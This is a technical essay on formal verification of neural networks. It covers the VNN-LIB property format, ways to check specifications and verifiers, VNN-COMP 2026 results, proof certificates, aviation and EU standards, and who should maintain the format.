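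Constant networks can't reveal wrong bounds, because their outputs don't depend on the input. For that, the fault has to be in a known place. A distance of 1,550 feet normalises to −0.302701, so the reviewer can build a one-layer network with

Y_0 = X_0 + 0.302701

and the other four outputs fixed at 0. Clear of conflict then has the lowest score only up to 1,550 feet. The correct query covers distances from 1,500 feet, so the answer is sat. With the wrong constant, the query starts at about 1,650 feet and the answer is unsat.

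For a robustness specification, the reviewer can instead widen the permitted change until each pixel can take any value. Any classifier that uses more than one label must then violate the specification. If the verifier still returns unsat, either the query or the verifier is wrong.

### Comparing two encodings

Two people can write the same query in very different ways, so comparing the text isn't much use. An ordinary SMT solver can compare the meaning. If A and B stand for all the conditions in the two versions, the solver receives

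```
(assert A)
(assert (not B))
```

and then the same with A and B exchanged. The solver doesn't need the network, because it can choose any values for the outputs. If both answers are unsat, the two versions agree for every possible network. Otherwise, the solver returns a case on which they differ, such as a tie that only one version counts as a violation. VNN-LIB 1.0 is close enough to the solver's own language that this takes only small changes to the file.

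Comparing two encodings can reveal a mismatch, as in a pair published by Cordeiro and colleagues. They print part of a VNN-LIB robustness query for 792 inputs, then a Vehicle specification for what they call the same data set, in which each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The query probably came from VNN-COMP's distribution-shift benchmark, whose network has 792 inputs. The mismatch does no harm in an illustration, but in practice one of the two files would not fit the network.

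Disagreements may also come from the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues summarise Property 3 as covering an intruder "directly ahead", and two people given only that phrase would probably choose different angles. It is better to discover this before verification. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both people may have missed the negative headings.

### Whether the query or the verifier is at fault

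Replaying a counterexample through the network helps locate an error. If the input and the network's actual output don't meet the query's constraints, and the mismatch is too large to be a rounding difference, the verifier is wrong. If they meet the constraints but the behaviour is acceptable under the requirement, the specification is wrong. If they meet the constraints and break the requirement, the fault is in the network.

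An unsat answer comes with no counterexample to check. The best substitute is to run the verifier on problems with known answers, but most benchmarks are unsuitable because their proposers often remove images that a quick attack can misclassify, considering them too easy. VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason, according to its proposers. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, about 18% of instances have counterexamples, which were kept on purpose.

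SAT ReLU avoids the problem because its author knows every answer. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable instances and found 49 of the 50 solutions, but received a penalty on the remaining instance. SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples. Of its 60 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 14, found counterexamples for 45 and received a penalty on the remaining one. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool. CORA proved 14 instances and found no counterexamples, but it received no penalty, so a verifier can miss counterexamples without wrongly reporting that none exist. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

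### What the 2026 error counts include

Ladner and colleagues count "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. These are the totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Penalised answers | Where the penalties came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | safeNLP (661) and many others |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
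| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, had none.

A tool can be penalized even when its verdict is right. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for output, which made them invalid. The figures support this explanation and suggest that many of Agate's verdicts were probably right, since it received no credit for any violation in the track, and its 661 penalties on safeNLP almost equal the 662 violations that other tools found there.

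The bug can't explain all of Agate's penalties, though. On the power-grid benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties, but α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of the penalties must concern properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. Shriver says he has since fixed the bug and improved the tests.

The count also misses errors. SobolBox's unsat answers are unsound by design, yet it received only two penalties and got credit for 204 unsat answers. One of the credited answers was for a cGAN instance that α,β-CROWN left undecided, and no other tool gave a valid counterexample to contradict it. So far, judging tools against known answers on benchmarks such as SAT ReLU is only an idea for future competitions.

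The rules for accepting counterexamples also affect the count. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the regular track twice. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox's total rose from 55 to 437 and CORA's from 2 to 20.

Anyone who needs to rely on an unsat answer should run a second verifier that uses a different method. This protects against faults in one tool but not against a wrong query, because both verifiers would correctly prove the same wrong property.

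### Specifications and language models

A language model could write the first version of a query, or the independent second one. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) measured performance on a similar task. Its models turned plain-language specifications into the weights of small networks rather than into properties, but both tasks require turning a description into exact numbers.

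Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random details: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that set the network weights for each one, with no training data and only one attempt. The researchers proved 25 of the 30 networks exact for every input in their stated domains. The five tax networks were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole dollar, inside the $1 limit set in advance. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30 tasks, or 25 when it had more time to reason and could run code.

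These are good results, but the tasks were easier to specify than most network properties because each description was complete and a program could calculate the right answer for any input. A requirement such as "directly ahead" gives no numbers, so the model has to choose them. A separate session wrote the task generator, the prompt and the reference solutions before running the study, so a misunderstanding in that session could have affected both the tasks and the marking.

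In an earlier set of 15 networks, the model wrote one constant as 4 instead of 5 in a network that calculates the day of the week, so every date came out a day off. The network ran normally, and only a comparison with known dates could reveal the error. A review has to catch errors of this kind, and a wrong normalisation constant in a query is just as hard to see.

Language models can also write the verifier. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second at VNN-COMP 2026 with 3,108 correct answers and no penalties. They could compare it with other tools on thousands of instances from earlier competitions. Someone writing a new specification has no such collection and must create the known answers by hand, with test points and faulty networks like those for Property 3.

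## Using a common format as evidence in a standards-based assessment

An assessor decides for an authority or certification body whether a product meets a standard. A review can satisfy the team that wrote a specification, but the assessor has to reach the same view from documents, sometimes years later. If the claim is that no input violates a property, the assessor should first examine the file that states the property.

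### What an assessor needs from a property file

The specification file needs one fixed meaning so that the developer's verifier and the assessor's check the same property. It also needs a version number that a report can cite. Pilots and engineers have to be able to read it, since they know whether 0.06 radians is a sensible reading of "directly ahead" and the assessor may not. Someone must be able to trace it to the requirement it came from and run it with a second verifier. Aircraft stay in service for decades, so the file has to make sense long after the people who wrote it have left.

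| Need | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Vehicle or CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | No, because it has no grammar or semantics | Mostly, but the definitions for ONNX are unfinished | Partly, because the meaning depends on software that is still changing |
| Citable version | No, because the file has no version line | Yes, in the first line | Only if someone records the tool's release separately |
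| Readable by domain experts | Poor: numbered variables, normalised bounds, reversed condition | Slightly better: real names and indices, but the same bounds and reversal | Best: physical units and "for every" |
| Link to the requirement | Comments only | Comments only | Better: the property has a name, and the file can include the embedding function |
| Repeatable with a second tool | Usually, if the query is simple | Yes for simple queries, but fewer tools handle relational ones | CAISAR supports nine tools, but Vehicle depends on who can read its queries |
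| Long-term storage | Plain text, but readers must know the competition's conventions | Plain text with a published grammar | Risky without a working copy of the software |

The safest choice is to store a high-level specification together with the VNN-LIB 2.0 queries that its compiler produces. Domain experts can read the specification, and any verifier that supports 2.0 can run the queries. The assessor then has to check that the two agree, for example by compiling the specification again. The queries are worth keeping because the specification may become hard to run. For example, a property written in DNNV's language is already awkward to run four years after DNNV's last release.

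None of these formats has a place for the reason behind a number. Property 3 starts at 1,500 feet in all of them, and the reason it doesn't start at 1,000 has to go in a separate document.

### What the standards contain about formats

The closest international standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for neural networks. Its scope, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for the planned European adoption (*prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*), is how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". The scope doesn't mention a notation or file format, and it covers only robustness, so a property such as ACAS Xu Property 3 may fall outside it. ISO/IEC has drafted a companion, Part 3, with a similar scope for statistical methods. According to Fink, a researcher at CERN, ISO/IEC 24029 recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, but that recommendation doesn't specify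 how an applicant should write the property.

In the European Union, standards for the AI Act could give a format legal weight, because companies that follow them can obtain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI* lists robustness as item 7 of the European Commission's request for these standards. Work on that item has moved around:

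- In May 2025, the German standards body began a project for Part 2 of a trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this part as covering accuracy and robustness through "high-level horizontal requirements".
- By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), Luxembourg's official overview, lists three parts of prEN 18229, none of them on robustness.
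- On 4 August 2026, a separate Part 5 on robustness began, according to DIN.

Part 5 is too new to settle any questions about formats. "Horizontal" requirements apply to all kinds of AI systems, so a file format for neural network queries would not belong among them.

A proposal to add one might also come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote when the public enquiry is positive, and defers comments from the enquiry to the next version. It is unclear whether the procedure will apply to Part 5.

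Aviation has its own draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, from a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. Kirov's 2026 talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes it as still in development. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) outlined an earlier state of the draft as four stages: train the model, verify it, implement it, and show that the implementation preserves the verified properties. The outline does not name a notation. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) covers conventional software, and its summary refers only to "some formal notation".

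None of these public scopes, project entries or outlines specifies a format for properties, but the full texts could, since a scope statement leaves out most of a standard.

A more immediate problem is that Cofer's outline and verification researchers use the word "robustness" differently. In the outline, *stability* concerns small changes around training points, which is roughly what verification researchers call local robustness. *Robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions engineers design the system for. An applicant could therefore submit a valid proof of local robustness under *robustness* when it belongs under *stability*. An assessor who has the query can see which of the two the proof covers.

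### The EASA and Collins report

The best precedent is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. Its example is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less dangerous than one in a collision avoidance system.

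Four Collins researchers describe how the requirements became properties. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, started from requirements such as stability and monotonicity and went through these steps:

1. They wrote each requirement as a mathematical property of all inputs.
2. They replaced it with a set of local properties, each about the surroundings of one point in the test data, so that existing tools could handle it efficiently.
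3. They encoded the local properties as linear constraints.
4. They verified these by combining abstract interpretation, which computes a range containing every possible output, with a search for violations by simulation.

To illustrate, suppose the network predicts 200 hours for one bearing in the test data. The requirement is that the estimate moves by less than 20 hours when two of the inputs change by up to 5%. The query fixes the other inputs, gives these two a range of 5% either way, and ends with the violation:

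```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y_0 180.0))
  (and (>= Y_0 220.0))))
```

An unsat answer covers only the region around a single test point. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to show that their local properties are a good substitute for the global one and to bound the error. An assessor would have to ask for that evidence and the error bound separately, because the query files can't contain them.

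"Stability" did not have its control-theory meaning here, and "monotonicity" concerned how one health indicator's values change over time, not how the estimate changes with an input. A reader who saw only "monotonic" in a certificate would probably assume the wrong property.

Neither EASA's summary nor the paper's abstract names the verifier. The paper cites both Marabou and NNV, and abstract interpretation fits NNV better than Marabou. EASA states that the report recommends no particular methods or tools, and that existing tools need to scale better. Cofer's slides list α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet, and refer readers to VNN-COMP for other leading tools.

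The benchmark, collins-rul-cnn, predates the report. Collins proposed it for the 2022 competition, and Müller and colleagues say it was meant to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry into closer contact. It has three kinds of property: robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs; monotonicity; and "if-then" properties, which link input ranges to a condition on the output. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe the public materials, which include the ONNX models, example VNN-LIB files, test data and the procedures that generate the properties.

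Those procedures are the most useful part for an assessor, because they show where each bound came from. Anyone can also use the common formats to run a different verifier on the same question. But the competition tests verifiers, and no one in it checks whether the properties express what a maintenance engineer needs.

EASA planned to use ForMuLA as an input to MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022. EASA chose ACAS Xu as one of the project's three use cases, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announces the project's final report, the findings will support the agency's rulemaking on AI.

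### An evidence package for ACAS Xu Property 3

A property file is only one part of the evidence. For Property 3 and one network, the package could contain the following:

| Item | Content | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Identifier, version and approved wording, with the numbers chosen for "directly ahead" | Nobody can tell whether the query is too narrow |
| Embedding function | The five means and ranges, and the deployed code that uses them | A wrong constant shifts the distances covered |
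| Query | The VNN-LIB 2.0 file and its hash, with the high-level source if there is one | Someone may edit the file after the proof |
| Model | The ONNX file and its hash | The proof may be for another of the 45 networks |
| Opset | The number that the ONNX file declares | A later tool may apply different operator definitions |
| Number type | `float32` or `real`, and for `real` an argument about rounding | The proof may not hold for the deployed arithmetic |
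| Verifier | Name, version, settings, command line and hardware | A second person can't repeat the run |
| Result | unsat, with a proof certificate if the tool can produce one | A timeout may pass for a proof |
| Log | The complete output, including warnings | Nobody can see whether the tool skipped or changed a constraint |

Katz and colleagues ran this property on 42 networks, so a complete package would need a hash, a result and a log for each one. Roy and colleagues stress that every verification task should record the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, and note that people sometimes leave them out.

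The command line belongs in the package because a 2.0 query doesn't name a model file. The query declares a network under a name the author chooses, and the user links that name to a file on the command line when starting the verifier. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same inputs and outputs, so the type checker would accept any of them.

The tool's settings also matter. In one MathWorks example, α,β-CROWN checks an ACAS Xu property with a long list of options, including 10,000 restarts for the counterexample search. Such options shouldn't turn a true property into a false one, but they can determine whether the tool finishes. Another MathWorks example shows that the company's own toolbox can check all the competition's ACAS Xu properties. An assessor who wants to use the toolbox for a second opinion on an α,β-CROWN result should first check that it isn't calling α,β-CROWN again.

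The applicant could make a run easier to repeat by submitting a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The VNN-COMP organisers have published their evaluation platform, and Ladner and colleagues explain that anyone can use it to run a tool in a container on their own server.

The package should also justify the input region. Liu argues in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that a counterexample outside the operational design domain has no meaning for certification. The usual approach takes the range of each input in the training data and allows every combination, even though many aircraft measurements depend on one another. With separate ranges for altitude and air temperature, the verifier could return a counterexample at 30 °C and 40,000 feet.

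Liu's alternative is the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express it as linear inequalities that relate the inputs. With many inputs, though, the hull may have too many faces to list. The hull can also leave out real situations that the data missed, so the applicant still has to show that the data are representative.

### Proof certificates

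With the package above, the assessor still has to trust the verifier's unsat answer. A proof certificate removes that need because it records the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

Take a network with one neuron, y = max(0, 2·x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1 and the requirement that y is at most 2. The query is whether y can exceed 2. A certificate divides the problem into two cases and gives a contradiction for each:

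- If 2·x1 − x2 is at least 0, then y = 2·x1 − x2. Multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 and adding −x2 ≤ 0 gives 2·x1 − x2 ≤ 2. This contradicts y > 2.
- If 2·x1 − x2 is below 0, then y = 0, which also contradicts y > 2.

For the first case, the certificate only has to record the multipliers, 2 and 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier finds them. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms that the cases cover every possibility, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or even prove correct.

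The number of cases can double with each ReLU, so a proof that took hours may produce an enormous certificate, which also takes time to check. A verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic may record slightly wrong multipliers, and an exact checker may then reject the certificate even though the property is true.

A certificate of this kind applies to the query over the real numbers. It doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network or show that the query matches the requirement. It can still expose one kind of specification error, an empty input set. A proof that never uses the network's outputs is a clear warning of this error. For example, the faulty version of Property 3 required a heading value both above 0.49338 and below −0.49338, so its certificate would consist of those two constraints.

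Assessors cannot yet routinely require certificates. Some verifiers produce them, and researchers have proved a checker correct in the theorem prover Imandra, but a common file format exists only as a proposal. Roy and colleagues attribute part of the delay to VNN-LIB 1.0, because a checker has to know exactly which mathematical problem the certificate solves. Version 2.0 supplies most of the definition a checker needs. The remaining gap, in the ONNX definitions, probably matters little for a `real` query on a small ReLU network.

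### Whether a standard should name a format

The main reason for a standard to name a common format is to make suppliers' claims comparable. Two suppliers may both claim that their networks are robust, but one means that the label stays the same and the other means that the scores change only slightly. If both submit queries in the same language, an assessor can compare the input regions and output conditions directly, and can rerun the queries without asking either supplier for its software.

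An authority could go further and publish the property itself, so that every collision avoidance network has to pass the same test. However, two suppliers may normalise distance differently, and a VNN-LIB file with normalised bounds fits only one of their networks. The authority would have to publish the property in physical units and let each supplier add its own embedding function, or require networks that accept physical units directly.

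One objection is that naming a format might lead applicants to focus on requirements it can express, such as properties of boxes around test points, and neglect requirements about probabilities or behaviour over time. This is a serious worry because it can happen even without a mandate. Kirov and colleagues, for example, began with properties of all inputs and reduced them to local ones to suit the available tools. To counter this, a standard could require applicants to list every safety requirement, including those with no formal property, and the evidence for each. The list would only help if assessors examined the informal entries as closely as the proofs.

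The other objection is that if a standard makes a format compulsory too early, applicants might have to keep using it after better versions appear. A standard written in 2023, when EASA and Collins published their report, could only have named VNN-LIB 1.0, which has no grammar. Version 2.0 was less than ten months old in early October 2026 and still lacked a finished definition for ONNX.

A standard can avoid most of this by requiring features instead of a particular format: a published grammar, a defined meaning, a version number in the file, and at least two independent tools that can read it. It could then name VNN-LIB 2.0 as one accepted way to meet the requirement for the properties it can express, and let applicants justify another notation for those it can't.

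## Who should maintain a common format

If a standard names VNN-LIB 2.0, assessors will depend on whoever can change it. That is currently a small group of academics who work closely with the people who build verifiers and run VNN-COMP.

### How VNN-LIB is maintained now

Two researchers at the University of Genoa and two at the University of Sassari wrote the paper on version 1.0. Demarchi and colleagues built the accompanying converter on pyNeVer, a library that can also verify networks, so verification researchers shaped the format from the start. They modeled the format on SMT-LIB and similar problem libraries, which had developed alongside competitions.

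Version 2.0 came mostly from the University of Western Australia. In *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, Daggitt (2025) described it as the work of two master's students, assisted by the original Italian team. Ann Roy worked on the syntax, the semantics and the Agda version. Allen Antony worked on the syntax and the C++ and Python libraries. Andrea Gimelli, from Genoa, contributed to the syntax. Roy and colleagues also thank 16 other people, including developers of Marabou, NNV, PyRAT and DNNV.

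Daggitt sent the first rough draft to a mailing list on 31 July 2025. He offered 30- to 60-minute meetings and invited comments by email or on GitHub. The final version followed four and a half months later. Roy and colleagues report that they consulted the community extensively and that the feedback was "overwhelmingly positive".

Outsiders can't easily check this. The public thread contains only Daggitt's request, and the vnn-list index shows 27 conversations since 2019, only two of them about the format. Most of the discussion probably took place in meetings and private emails, so someone who missed them has no obvious way to learn which objections the authors rejected, or why.

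Proposals for the next version go to the same people. In the release announcement, Daggitt invited anyone who wanted more features to get in touch, and offered students' help with upgrading existing verifiers. But students eventually graduate, and the announcement names no permanent staff or budget.

VNN-COMP is the main reason teams follow the format, because a team that ignores a new version can't compete. Daggitt hoped to have version 2.0 adopted for the 2026 competition if it met with "community approval", and benchmark proposers did adopt it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers also want to use the standard's command-line format when they move entirely to 2.0 in 2027.

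### Decision rights

The competition has written rules for some decisions. For example, VNN-COMP (2025) gave each tool team one vote on benchmarks. In *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, Wooding (2026) scheduled a rules meeting for 2 April, final rules for 1 May and the benchmark vote for 29 May, and invited people to help organise the competition.

There seems to be no comparable rule for the format. Daggitt's two messages don't define "community approval", and neither they nor Roy and colleagues' paper explains who can approve version 2.1, who decides when the authors disagree, who takes over if Daggitt leaves, or how long old versions will be supported. Researchers can manage without these rules because they can talk to the authors, but a manufacturer that has to defend a proof in 15 years needs more than that.

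### Four possible homes

**An academic steering group.** Clark Barrett, Pascal Fontaine and Cesare Tinelli co-ordinate SMT-LIB. SMT-LIB's *Contacts and Contributions* describes how substantial extensions are usually added. Someone proposes the extension to the organisers or at the yearly SMT workshop, and an initial discussion considers whether it is in scope, whether enough people want it and whether applications would supply enough benchmarks. If so, a working group open to anyone prepares a detailed proposal, with at least one organiser taking part to check that it is technically sound. The group presents the proposal on the public discussion list and revises it before it enters the standard.

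The process has no vote and no deadlines, so in practice the co-ordinators decide. It also tends to be slow. Version 2.6 appeared in 2017 and version 2.7 in 2025. VNN-LIB could easily copy this model because the two communities overlap. Barrett, for example, opened vnn-list in 2019 and co-wrote *Reluplex*.

**The VNN-COMP organisers** have the shortest cycle and already test whether tools can read the files. But their main job is to produce a fair ranking each July, which doesn't require a precise language, and they used version 1.0 for years without a grammar. They also change the rules every year, as they did in 2026 for numerical tolerance, while an assessor needs a stable definition.

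**An industry foundation.** ONNX has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation since 2019. Contributors elect its steering committee, and permanent special interest groups approve the work of temporary working groups. Maintaining the query language there would put it next to the format it depends on, and companies with products to maintain would have a reason to pay for the work. But most ONNX users run networks and never verify them, so a change that verifiers need could wait behind many that are irrelevant to verification. ONNX lacks a formal semantics, which suggests that precise definitions have not been a priority.

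A **formal standards body** such as ISO/IEC has experts draft a standard in committee and national bodies vote on it. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. CEN and CENELEC also rely on national members. These bodies can supply the formal status and continuity that the other three lack, but they usually take years, and few national delegates would know how a float32 query differs from a `real` one.

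| | SMT-LIB | VNN-COMP | ONNX | ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No deadlines; often years | Yearly | Several opsets in some years | Typically about three years |
| Text | Free online | Free online | Free online | Usually sold |
| Who decides | Co-ordinators, after open discussion | Organisers for rules, tool teams for benchmarks | Elected committee and interest groups | National bodies |
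| Patents | No policy on its contributions page | No policy on its website | Contributors grant patent rights through the licence | Holders declare whether they will license, free or on reasonable terms |
| Funding | Mostly researchers' time | Organisers' budget and sponsors | Companies and the foundation | Members, sales and experts' employers |
| Conformance | Large benchmark library | The competition itself | Public operator tests | Needs separate tests |
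| Use in regulation | Possible, but without special status | Awkward, because rules change yearly | Possible, but without special status | Designed for it |

Selling standards matters less in Europe than it used to. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to harmonised standards, which support EU law.

None of the four would give VNN-LIB a full conformance test immediately. The closest thing now is the *VNN-LIB Solver Database*, which records the features that each verifier claims to support. A developer adds a verifier through a public request on GitHub, and anyone can see the recorded answers before a maintainer accepts them. But a maintainer could still accept a verifier that reads `<` as `<=`. A proper test would need a few hundred small queries with known answers, including ties, empty input sets and files that the parser must reject. Writing them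 would take weeks, and whoever maintains the format could start now.

### A worked case: adding derivatives

A pending proposal would let queries refer to a network's derivatives (its slopes). This seemingly small addition would require someone to settle a question that can change a verifier's answer.

Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

The function f always returns x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. However, the slope of each ReLU is undefined at 0. Training software such as PyTorch uses 0 there by convention, and a verifier that does the same computes a slope of 0 for f at x = 0. If the query is whether the slope can be below 0.5, that verifier returns sat, although the mathematical answer is unsat.

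A third option is to exclude the corners, which gives the right answer here but would be wrong for a property about the corners themselves. The maintainers would also have to restrict derivatives to `real` queries or define them separately for floating-point networks, whose outputs change in tiny jumps and have no ordinary slope.

There is no published timetable for the proposal, so these times are rough estimates based on how each body has worked before:

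| Model | Who would settle the slope at a corner | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB today | Daggitt and his co-authors, after asking tool teams | 5 to 9 months |
| SMT-LIB process | An open working group, then the co-ordinators | 1 to 2 years |
| VNN-COMP | The organisers, after the rules meeting | Under a year |
| ONNX | The group responsible for operators | 6 months to 2 years |
| ISO/IEC | A committee, then national bodies | About 3 years |

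Under the competition's rules, the benchmark vote would matter as much as the definition. If fewer than half the teams voted for a benchmark with derivatives, it would go to the extended track, and most developers would have little reason to implement them. Under SMT-LIB's process, the same lack of interest could stop the proposal at the first discussion.

The fast routes are risky here. Whoever decides in five months will probably adopt the convention that existing tools compute, because that requires the least work, but it might be the wrong one for certification. But three years is too long for a feature that researchers haven't tried, and a committee can't know which definition works until someone has written benchmarks for it. The SMT-LIB process handles this best because it requires likely benchmarks before anyone drafts the text and a public proposal before anyone adopts it.

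### Conflicts of interest

The people who build the tools also write the format, propose the benchmarks and organise the competition. The VNN-COMP 2026 report has nine authors, seven of whom work at institutions that entered a tool. Those tools took second to sixth place. The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, which accounted for 29% of the maximum score because all benchmarks have equal weight. In total, competing teams or their members proposed at least 12 of the 24.

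None of this shows that anyone cheated. Ladner and colleagues publish the teams, proposers and results, and the penalty for wrong answers applied to organisers' tools too. For example, nnenum, which comes from the university of one of the general chairs, had 58 penalised answers.

The more likely problem is unintended bias. For several image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed properties that the basic CROWN method could prove. This makes the benchmarks harder, even for the team's own tool, but it also lets their method determine what counts as hard. The vision transformer benchmark came from the team's research on such networks, so they had a head start.

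The format can be biased in the same way. Its `real` type allows verifiers that ignore rounding to comply. This was probably the right choice, since a strict rule would have left almost no tools to use. But it also spared tool developers the hardest part of the job, and a certification authority involved in the design might have argued for a deadline to do it. Daggitt co-wrote the papers on Vehicle, a compiler that produces queries, and the second version of Marabou, a verifier that answers them. Roy and colleagues declare no competing interests, which is normal for academic papers when nobody has a financial stake.

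An obvious argument for leaving the format to verification researchers is that they have the expertise. Few others know which constraints a verifier can handle or where parsers disagree, and a format that tool authors dislike will go unused. Version 1.0 had problems even though verification researchers wrote it, so replacing them with people who know less would be unlikely to help.

This is a good argument for including tool authors, but not for leaving all the decisions to them. The engineers who write requirements and the assessors who read proofs have expertise too, but the published process gives them no particular role. They would probably care more about comments that link a query to its requirement, or about how long old files stay valid, than about adding another operator.

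Other competitions limit the problem in simple ways. CHC-COMP (2026), a competition for solvers of logical formulas called constrained Horn clauses, announced before the deadline that its organisers had contributed to two of the competing solvers. SV-COMP, the software verification competition, offers prizes of €3,000, €1,500 and €500 in one category, but teams with employees of the sponsor, Huawei, are not eligible for them. VNN-COMP also invites sponsors to support cash prizes, so it could use a similar rule. For the format, it might be enough to list each maintainer's tools publicly and require two people from different teams to approve a change.

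### A community format with a citable version

A standards body can cite VNN-LIB without maintaining it. The community could keep developing the language while a standard refers to one dated version, as has happened with other formats.

The industry consortium OASIS maintains OpenDocument, the file format used by LibreOffice. ISO/IEC published the first version as a standard in 2006, about a year and a half after OASIS approved it. OASIS finished version 1.2 in 2011, but ISO/IEC didn't publish it until 2015. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. When the community released version 3.0 in 2024, the ISO/IEC standard still described version 2.2.1.

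Assessors can tolerate these delays because they mainly need the cited text to stay the same. The delays are harder on developers, who may have to support both the cited version and the current one for years. For VNN-LIB, that would be manageable if old queries remained valid in new versions. Version 2.0 is not backward compatible with 1.0, so the maintainers would have to promise compatibility for future versions.

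A steering group that follows SMT-LIB's process could maintain the text, with at most one seat per tool team and at least one for people who write or assess safety requirements. VNN-COMP could try new features in its extended track before the group adopts them. The definitions of the network operators belong with ONNX, and its safety-related profile is the most likely source. Dividing the work this way looks better than handing the language to any one of the four, though no one seems to have published such a proposal.

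A standards body could then cite a particular edition, but the citation would have to name the ONNX opset and the network theory as well as "VNN-LIB 2.0", because the same query can have different answers under different opsets or theories. The citation would also need to point to a permanent copy of the text. Roy and colleagues have already put a frozen version of their Agda formalisation in a public archive with a permanent identifier. They could do the same for the standard document, which Daggitt released as an email attachment and on the project's website.
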